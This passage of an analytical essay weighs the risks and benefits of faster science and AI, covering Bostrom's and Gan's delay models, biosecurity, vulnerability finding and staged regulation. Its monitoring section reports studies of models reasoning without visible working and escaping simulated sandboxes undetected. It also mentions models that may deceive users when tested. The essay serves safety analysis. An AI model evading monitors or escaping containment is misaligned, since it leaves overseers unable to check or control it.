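The benefits of that year of science come late and go to the grandchild, whose income is 0.25% higher. Clancy values a healthy year of life as much as a 1% raise for 200 people for a year, so the extra income is worth 0.125% of a lifetime. The grandchild also lives about 0.26% longer, because global life expectancy has been rising by about a third of a year annually and Clancy credits science with 56% of that. Science is worthwhile if 2d is less than 0.125% + 0.26%, or if d is below about 0.19% a year.

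The full model has longer delays. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. He assumes that the time of perils begins in 15 years, and that each year there is a 2% chance of a change so large that past trends stop applying. The chance that they still apply is 74% in year 15 but only 22% in year 74, so early dangers count for much more than late benefits. The benefits of science still outweigh the dangers unless d exceeds 0.13% to 0.15%, depending on how he models health. The lower figure corresponds to about 10.6 million extra deaths a year, roughly the number of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2021.

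Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament whose participants included 14 biosecurity experts and up to 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply about 170,000 extra deaths a year, and the experts' answers about 3.1 million. Both are well below the break-even level. Without a time of perils, a dollar spent on science would do as much good as giving a dollar to each of 69 people who earn $50,000 a year. With the superforecasters' estimate of the danger, the number falls to 68, and with the experts' it falls to 48.

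### What extinction does to the calculation

An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. Clancy therefore calculates how valuable the long-run future would have to be for an extra year of science to do more harm than good. He measures that value in years of the world's present welfare:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of dying, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
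| Added chance of extinction, per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Future value above which science does net harm | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The lower figures in the last row come from the more realistic model of health. In that model, using the experts' forecasts, a year of science adds the equivalent of 0.0217 years of the world's present welfare, or about eight days. Multiplying 0.0217 by 4,375 gives 95 years.

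The 95-year threshold for the future's value is low, since even a 10% chance of another thousand years like the present is worth 100 years. Someone who accepts the experts' forecasts and cares about future generations should therefore probably oppose speeding up science as a whole. If they accept the superforecasters' forecasts instead, they should support it unless they expect an extremely long or prosperous future.

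The two groups disagree far less about large pandemics than about extinction. The typical superforecaster gave a 4% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the typical expert gave about 10%. Their implied extinction risks, however, differ about 140-fold. The tournament pays prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030, so nobody will learn soon which group was right about extinction.

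Clancy nevertheless thinks that faster science is very unlikely to be harmful on balance. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. He also sees a 50% chance that the time of perils can still be delayed. Pausing science wouldn't delay it if the necessary discoveries are already published, or if AI will supply them anyway. He gives a 50% chance that science can't shorten the danger by producing better defences. Multiplying the three gives about a 6% chance that faster science is harmful on balance.

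The result of this multiplication could easily be wrong, because the three probabilities are guesses and may not be independent. If the experts are right about how deadly engineered viruses will be, good defences may also be harder to find. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the danger is worse than the experts think.

Even if 6% is right, it is the chance that faster science does harm, not the size of the harm. Six percent of the experts' extinction risk is about 1 in 70,000 for each extra year in danger. If a year of science is worth about ten days of present welfare, it does more harm than good once the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. Better defences would raise that threshold by ending the danger sooner. Clancy doesn't treat 6% as negligible, and recommends reducing the risks while speeding up science.

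### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Jones compared research to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects that comparison for AI because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

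Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and they have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

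(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. The 97% figure also assumes that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If they discount each later year by 3%, the threshold for the 1,400-year case falls to about 44%.

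Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should launch superintelligence at a 97% risk, because waiting might be better still. In his timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch and m₁ of 0.07% after a successful one. The risk of a launch starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

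If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
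| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is about 19% after 9.4 years. Another year of research would then lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and 81% of them would have survived a launch. That loss is also about two percentage points, so further waiting stops being worthwhile.

In later versions of the model, safety research advances fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret projects, or let computing power accumulate so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

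### Who is the patient?

The surgery comparison works for individuals, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. It doesn't work for humanity, because those deaths won't end the species. Bostrom says that he is leaving future generations for later work and that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete view of ethics, but excluding future generations largely determines his answer.

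In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the example with a 50% starting risk, this sacrifice would extend the wait from 9 years to nearly 20 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

The model also overestimates deaths during a short delay. It assumes 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With a death rate of 0.8%, the best launch date in the same example would again be almost 20 years away. The true best date would be somewhat sooner, because people alive now would die at a higher rate as they aged.

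Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the risk could also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. Under his simplest formula, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the formula only shows the effect on average life expectancy, and that choosing people to kill may be morally different from allowing a risky technology. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means the 97% figure can't be used to decide what risk is acceptable.

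Patients also consent to their operations, and the mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Old and sick people might well choose differently from young and healthy ones, as Bostrom notes, but a launch would impose the same gamble on all of them.

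Others in the discussion pointed out that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. In his main calculations, he also treats death as the worst outcome, although a badly controlled superintelligence, or people who used one to dominate everyone else, could do worse than kill people.

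### When slowing AI down makes it safer

Bostrom assumes that waiting makes AI safer at a known rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when nobody knows the rate. Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

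His starting figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judges that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers typically answered 5% to 10%, and a forecasting group that put the risk at 25% by 2100.

In Gan's model, the hazard rate at any moment is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

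Here h is the state risk from the AI now in use, k is the transition risk of each advance, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Unless S grows in the meantime, a steadily slower pace makes a catastrophe more likely, because it adds state risk without reducing transition risk.

A month's pause lowers the risk if the research done in that month removes more future danger than another month with the current AI adds. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research removes about 8% of all later danger. At the start, when nearly all the danger lies ahead, this reduces the total hazard H by 0.119, while the extra month of exposure adds only 0.002. Even if research were about 50 times less productive, a short pause would not raise the risk. By month 16, the current AI is so dangerous, and so little of the remaining danger can be prevented, that a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds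 more danger than it removes.

Gan then considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly danger without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up. The cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the final AI would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve its danger almost six times. Even with all available computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 plus a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

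One workable plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the original path takes an eighth of the company's computers instead of half. The company can use the rest to continue safety research.

This plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 2% if research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and to 8% if it is only 69% as productive. But customers would receive no AI services from the company for 30 months, and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

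If safety research achieves nothing, many ways of slowing AI development increase catastrophic risk. Reserving most computing power for customers and safety research slows development by a year and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Forcing developers to do their research with older AI raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the AI in use is most dangerous.

A year-long pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power would grow during the pause, so developers would later spend less time with the most dangerous systems. But if hurried advances are more dangerous, the burst of progress after the pause could raise the risk instead.

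Gan's result is not independent evidence that delay works, because he set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Those figures are the AI Futures Project's judgement of the effect of stricter regulation, which Gan represented as the pause. The model is more useful for showing how much the benefit of delay depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

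### What each calculation counts as a loss

| | Clancy | Bostrom | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What delay costs | Lower incomes and shorter lives, mostly decades from now | Deaths before a cure for ageing | More time with dangerous AI, and lost services |
| What delay gains | A later start to engineered pandemics | A safer launch | Safety knowledge before stronger AI arrives |
| Future generations | Count, with a value the reader must choose | Do not count | Not valued separately |
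| What decides the answer | Extinction forecasts and the value of the future | Whether future people count, and how fast AI becomes safer | How productive safety research is |

The first two calculations give very different limits on added danger. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, an extra year of science in Clancy's model would justify an added extinction risk of up to about 0.003%, using the superforecasters' estimate of ordinary pandemic deaths. In Bostrom's example with a 50% starting risk, launching superintelligence a year sooner would justify up to about 2%, more than 600 times as much. Bostrom expects speed to bring a cure for ageing, whereas Clancy expects a year of ordinary science to bring slightly higher incomes and a few more months of life. Bostrom also leaves out most of what extinction would destroy.

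Even Bostrom's way of counting would favour the delay in Gan's scenario if safety research works. Launching at a 75% risk would give people now alive an average of 350 more years. Waiting a year and launching at an 8% risk would give them about 1,260, even after accounting for those who died in the meantime. If the research achieved nothing and the delay raised the risk, waiting would be worse by either way of counting. So people who disagree about the value of future generations can still agree about a short pause if they agree on what researchers would accomplish during it.

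Researchers can at least try to measure that. In Gan's model, better evidence also reduces how much a regulator must give up for safety. A regulator confident that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, instead of only 69% as productive, could keep both promises by giving up 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%. That plan would leave an 8% risk of catastrophe, so the regulator would still have to decide whether to give up some of the saved services to lower the risk further.

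## Is AI speeding up protection as fast as danger?

Safety research, vaccines and software repairs do the most good when they are ready before the danger arrives. In the example of the dangerous tool and its countermeasure, AI would reduce the risk if it shortened the time between the two, and increase it if it brought the tool forward by more than the countermeasure. The gap closes only when people are using the countermeasure, so a vaccine has to be given and a software repair has to be installed.

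### Drugs and vaccines

AI has made designing proteins and drugs much faster. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson and colleagues (2025) had a team of AI agents design small antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus. The agents produced 92 designs, two of which bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model chose more than 36,000 mixtures for the robots to test and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

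The drug rentosertib is further along in testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein to target and to design a compound that blocks it. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in those taking the placebo. A trial that small can't show whether the drug helps patients live longer, so Insilico needs larger ones, as any developer would.

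Those later trials take most of the time. If AI reduced the 31-month laboratory stage to one day, patients would still wait almost ten years for an average drug.

AI could save more time if fewer of its drug candidates failed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, where researchers first look for a benefit to patients, about 40% succeeded, close to the usual rate. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at predicting which ones would treat a disease.

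Faster design would help even less with vaccines. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, so instant design would have saved at most 36 hours. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, 197 days passed before a vaccine entered a trial to test whether it worked, partly because of delays over blood samples and agreements, which better protein models would not shorten.

AI would help more if researchers used it before an outbreak to prepare and test vaccines against whole families of viruses. Somebody would still have to pay for trials of vaccines that might never be needed.

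### How much does AI help a novice?

An attacker needs knowledge, materials and practical skill. AI already supplies a great deal of the knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered 22% of the questions they were given in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, answered 44% correctly.

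Better answers don't necessarily make a beginner better at laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks like those virologists perform, randomly assigning them to use AI models or the internet alone. Four people in the AI group completed the core series, compared with five in the internet group.

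This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. There were so few successes in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to substantial help. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

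Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, a US research organisation, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that people rely too much on the need for practical skill as a barrier to making biological weapons. They think written guidance can convey more of this skill than safety assessments usually assume. The laboratory trial is evidence against a large effect from 2025 models, but not against their general argument, because a later model may explain more clearly or notice a beginner's mistakes.

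Attackers have other advantages that do not depend on AI. They can choose the pathogen and the moment of release, while defenders have to prepare for many pathogens. Defenders must also prove that a vaccine is safe, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. An attacker who doesn't care about safety can skip all of this. But attackers have to work in secret and can't easily test whether a weapon will work. General defences such as clean indoor air also protect people without defenders having to predict the pathogen.

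The same AI tool can often be used for both protection and harm. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen worked, and a mixture of them overcame resistance in three strains of bacteria. Doctors may one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics can't cure. The developers of the underlying model had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, which reduced the danger without giving up this benefit.

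If a new engineered virus appeared now, vaccination could probably begin seven months to a year later, judging by Bundibugyo and COVID-19. Delivering the vaccine would take months more. Even an outbreak that doubled once a month would grow about 90-fold in the first 197 days. AI has shortened the vaccine design stage, which comes first and was already the shortest.

Nobody has measured how much sooner AI will bring the virus itself. The best substitutes for a measurement are forecasts and trials with novices. The forecasts that Clancy used imply chances of extinction that differ by a factor of about 140, and the largest laboratory trial is too small to tell whether AI doubles novices' performance or doesn't help them at all.

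### Finding a flaw is only half the work

Computer security should suit defenders better. A software repair doesn't need years of study for side effects, and a company can send it to millions of machines in a day. AI has also become very good at finding flaws. On CyberGym, a test of this ability, language models went from finding under 20% of known flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

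But finding a flaw does not make anyone safer until someone repairs it. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of discovering a particular flaw. If defenders find it today and repair it in three months, the chance that attackers discover it before the repair is 1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3%. If attackers get AI too and their monthly rate rises to 10%, that chance rises to 26%. Defenders would have to finish the repair in nine days to bring it back to 3%.

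These rates are invented, but Anthropic has changed its rules for much the same reason. From January 2027, it will give software maintainers 30 days before it makes a serious flaw public and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit was based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay private for months. That assumption no longer holds because different models increasingly find the same flaws.

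A shorter disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers but does not itself fix the flaw. If they miss the deadline, publishing the flaw helps attackers find it, although it also lets users know to take precautions. Anthropic says it will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

Releasing a software fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Anyone who hasn't installed the new version is then in more danger than before. Anthropic therefore waits after a fix is available before sharing full technical details, but it is cutting that wait from 45 days to 30.

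### What happened to Anthropic's findings

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and large companies access to its strongest models so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of what happens to the flaws it finds.

The ledger shows many more discoveries than repairs, as Patrick Garrity found in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis from a security company:

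| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Findings listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 | 4,613 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 | 15 |

After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the public list, 5,276 confirmed flaws remained. Of these, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine), lists 217 (about 4%) as marked fixed, another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, and 193 as not yet reported to anyone outside. At the autumn's rate of 15 repairs in eight weeks, maintainers would need more than 50 years to fix the rest.

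More flaws have been fixed than the ledger shows. Garrity counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked fixed, which suggests that Anthropic is slow to update it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company had confirmed repairs for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, by the end of November. At the average rate since April, maintainers would take between four and five years to clear the backlog, provided nobody found any more flaws.

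Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out the repairs large companies make to their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times as many repairs as usual into its latest release, and that the software company Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

AI seems to help most where the same organisation finds the flaw, employs the people who fix it and controls the update. Open-source maintainers have a harder time. Someone has to check that each finding is real, and by October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws. It now offers maintainers a free scanner, which shifts the work of checking findings to them.

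Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 and judged that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. One project is weak evidence about the average quality of the reports, but it illustrates the work that maintainers must do to investigate false alarms.

Garrity concludes that the project has failed so far. He also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This second criticism is weaker than the first, because people often discover attacks long after they happen and the most worrying flaws are those not yet fixed.

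The financial research company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take about three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. That is a reasonable estimate of the present gap for ordinary software, but not for hospitals or water companies, which often run old equipment that they can't easily switch off. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that such organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

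We don't have a measurement of how quickly attackers find the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in eight weeks, which may mean other people are finding the same flaws. Many of those people are presumably defenders, since attackers have no reason to report what they find.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Weaknesses in cryptography are more worrying than ordinary flaws because a single one can affect every product that uses the same method. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both were testing unreleased models at the time. They told the US government first and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

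Here the countermeasure already exists. Cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to break much of today's encryption, so NIST, the US standards agency, published replacements in 2024, about two years ahead of the new weaknesses. These "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect them.

The replacement encryption was available early, but it was not yet fully in use. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to finish replacing their own systems. They have moved that date to the first half of 2027, which leaves a gap of up to seven months after the announcement. Organisations with less money and older equipment will probably take longer. Replacing the encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored to read later.

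Keeping the methods secret gives everyone more time to switch, but nobody can say how much, because two companies have already made these discoveries independently and a third could do the same. The companies point out that laboratories outside America are also doing this research, so they say defenders should look for weaknesses first. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

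That argument is persuasive when a replacement is ready. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar point in July, quoted by Simon Willison (2026). Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones and can discard those that fail. The exception would be if AI broke all the hard problems that such codes depend on.

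There is some reason to take that exception seriously. On 28 July, the day before Willison quoted Green, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack affected no systems in use. Finding the problem at that stage was a success for defence. If researchers broke one of the new standards after the whole internet had adopted it, there might be no replacement ready, and the gap would again be several years.

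### Research on AI itself

AI is also speeding up the work of making better AI. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) now do three days' work for every day its human researchers work, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents are also taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

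The agents' performance is still uneven, according to OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments suggest, because many other things could be bottlenecks. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI argues that automating AI research can help safety as much as anything else, since an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. It could look for failures in new models, test defences against dangerous agents or help secure critical infrastructure. If AI sped up every kind of research equally, the gap between a new danger and its safeguard would shrink, as it did in the earlier example when the tool and its countermeasure were both developed twice as fast.

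AI is unlikely to speed up protection and danger equally, though, because agents do best when they can measure success quickly. Researchers can test a model's code by running it, but they have no such simple test for whether the model would deceive its users, particularly if it can tell when someone is testing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a new model and a safeguard for it each take 12 months to develop without AI. Agents then do 80% of the work on the model and 50% of the work on the safeguard, ten times as fast as people would. The model now takes 3.4 months and the safeguard 6.6. Both projects are much faster, but the safeguard takes over three months longer than the model. OpenAI's November report tracks lines of code, research experiments and an index of model capabilities as its outputs, none of which measures safety.

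### Watching what the models do

Researchers have measured one part of safety, the monitoring of AI agents, and the results are discouraging. Developers often use a second AI system to monitor an agent by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested how well this works on new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

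According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the study, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model can do that much without writing anything.

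In another experiment, the researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The institute tested an early version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Even then, the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. A newer model that the institute did not name escaped in 32% of its attempts, so the escape rate has not risen steadily.

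Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, describes the possibility that models are getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. A model that refuses most harmful requests may be safer overall than an older one that attempted them more often and got caught. But developers rely on monitoring to learn whether a model is safe, so if monitoring gets worse, they will be less able to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its bad behaviour. This matters even more once AI systems do the safety research, because people will need some way to check the work.

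AISI's summary of the study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes incidents in which agents did not behave as their developers intended, including one during AISI's own tests. AISI thinks other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. So part of the danger is already here, and nobody can estimate how many months it will take to develop the countermeasure, unlike with a vaccine or a software repair.

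Developers can still choose to wait. In November Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to build new protections (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. In Gan's scenario, six weeks of safety research would remove about 11% of the remaining danger. The actual figure could be much higher or close to zero, depending on what the researchers build.

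## Which rules would keep the gains and limit the danger?

Anthropic voluntarily delayed its model for six weeks, but a company under more pressure from rivals might not have waited. Medicine's record suggests several rules that would rely less on a company's goodwill. Some already exist in part for AI and biology, but a rule that works for drugs can fail when the first accident is catastrophic.

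### Permission in stages

With staged permission, a regulator lets a few people use a new product under close supervision, and relaxes the supervision only if the results are good. Drug trials work like this, and Utah is applying the idea to AI that prescribes drugs.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes creams and other skin treatments for acne without a doctor's visit. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

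The first stage is a small burden, because patients still get their prescriptions and the company only has to pay for doctors' time. But 500 patients are too few to reliably reveal a rare harm. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 10% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. A stage this short is probably acceptable for acne creams, but stronger drugs need longer ones.

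In a Utah pilot program, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for 192 drugs since January, including drugs for high blood pressure and diabetes. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they take effect and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Staged permission also needs a stopping condition, set in advance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next, and that the state can cancel the pilot if the AI misses its safety benchmarks. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained that it had learned of the agreement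 only after it was made. The department refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable answer in the first phase, but it won't apply in later phases, when doctors no longer approve every renewal. The board, the state and the company would have the same test if there were a published error rate at which the AI would return to full review.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Makers of accelerated-approval drugs often left the benefit unconfirmed too, which is why FDORA lets the FDA require confirmatory trials to be under way before approval. Utah could compare patients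 who use the AI with patients who wait for a doctor, which is easiest before everyone can use the AI.

Some doctors think the stages do not replace proper qualification. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. The law professor Sara Gerke notes that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If Nolla's AI counts as a medical device, it may need the FDA's permission too.

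AI companies have also begun to release their most powerful models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to vetted security partners. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites reports that other people gained access within days. Anthropic could still have switched the model off, because it ran on computers the company controlled. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, anyone can keep a copy, so the last check has to come before publication.

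Laboratories could work in stages too. A regulator might let a laboratory spend a year working with a harmless relative of a dangerous virus while inspectors count torn gloves and failed filters. The laboratory would receive the dangerous virus only if the count stayed below a limit set in its licence. Few such limits exist for AI in biology. Experts told Teran that the field has produced many measurements without first deciding how much risk is tolerable, so a bad result does not lead to any particular decision.

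### An FDA for AI

A stricter rule would require companies to get a regulator's approval before they sell a product. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes how the government then chose a weaker system. Under President Trump's June executive order, companies can volunteer their models for a review of up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Officials had become alarmed by Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), but the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

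The system soon looked much less voluntary. The White House used export controls to stop foreigners, including those living in the US, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with tighter limits. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and got permission for a broad launch in July, as the Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts.

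Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls this "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an FDA for AI because companies could capture the regulator, or a government could use it to punish companies it dislikes. But he thinks the present system is worse in some ways, since outsiders don't know what made Fable too dangerous or, later, safe enough to return. A formal regulator would have to give reasons, and companies could appeal.

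If a company appealed against a refusal to approve its AI model, the model would stay off the market during the appeal. The drug Makena, by contrast, stayed on sale for 30 months while its manufacturer fought the FDA's proposal to withdraw it. Keeping the model off the market is safer if the regulator is right, but it delays the model's benefits if the refusal was a mistake.

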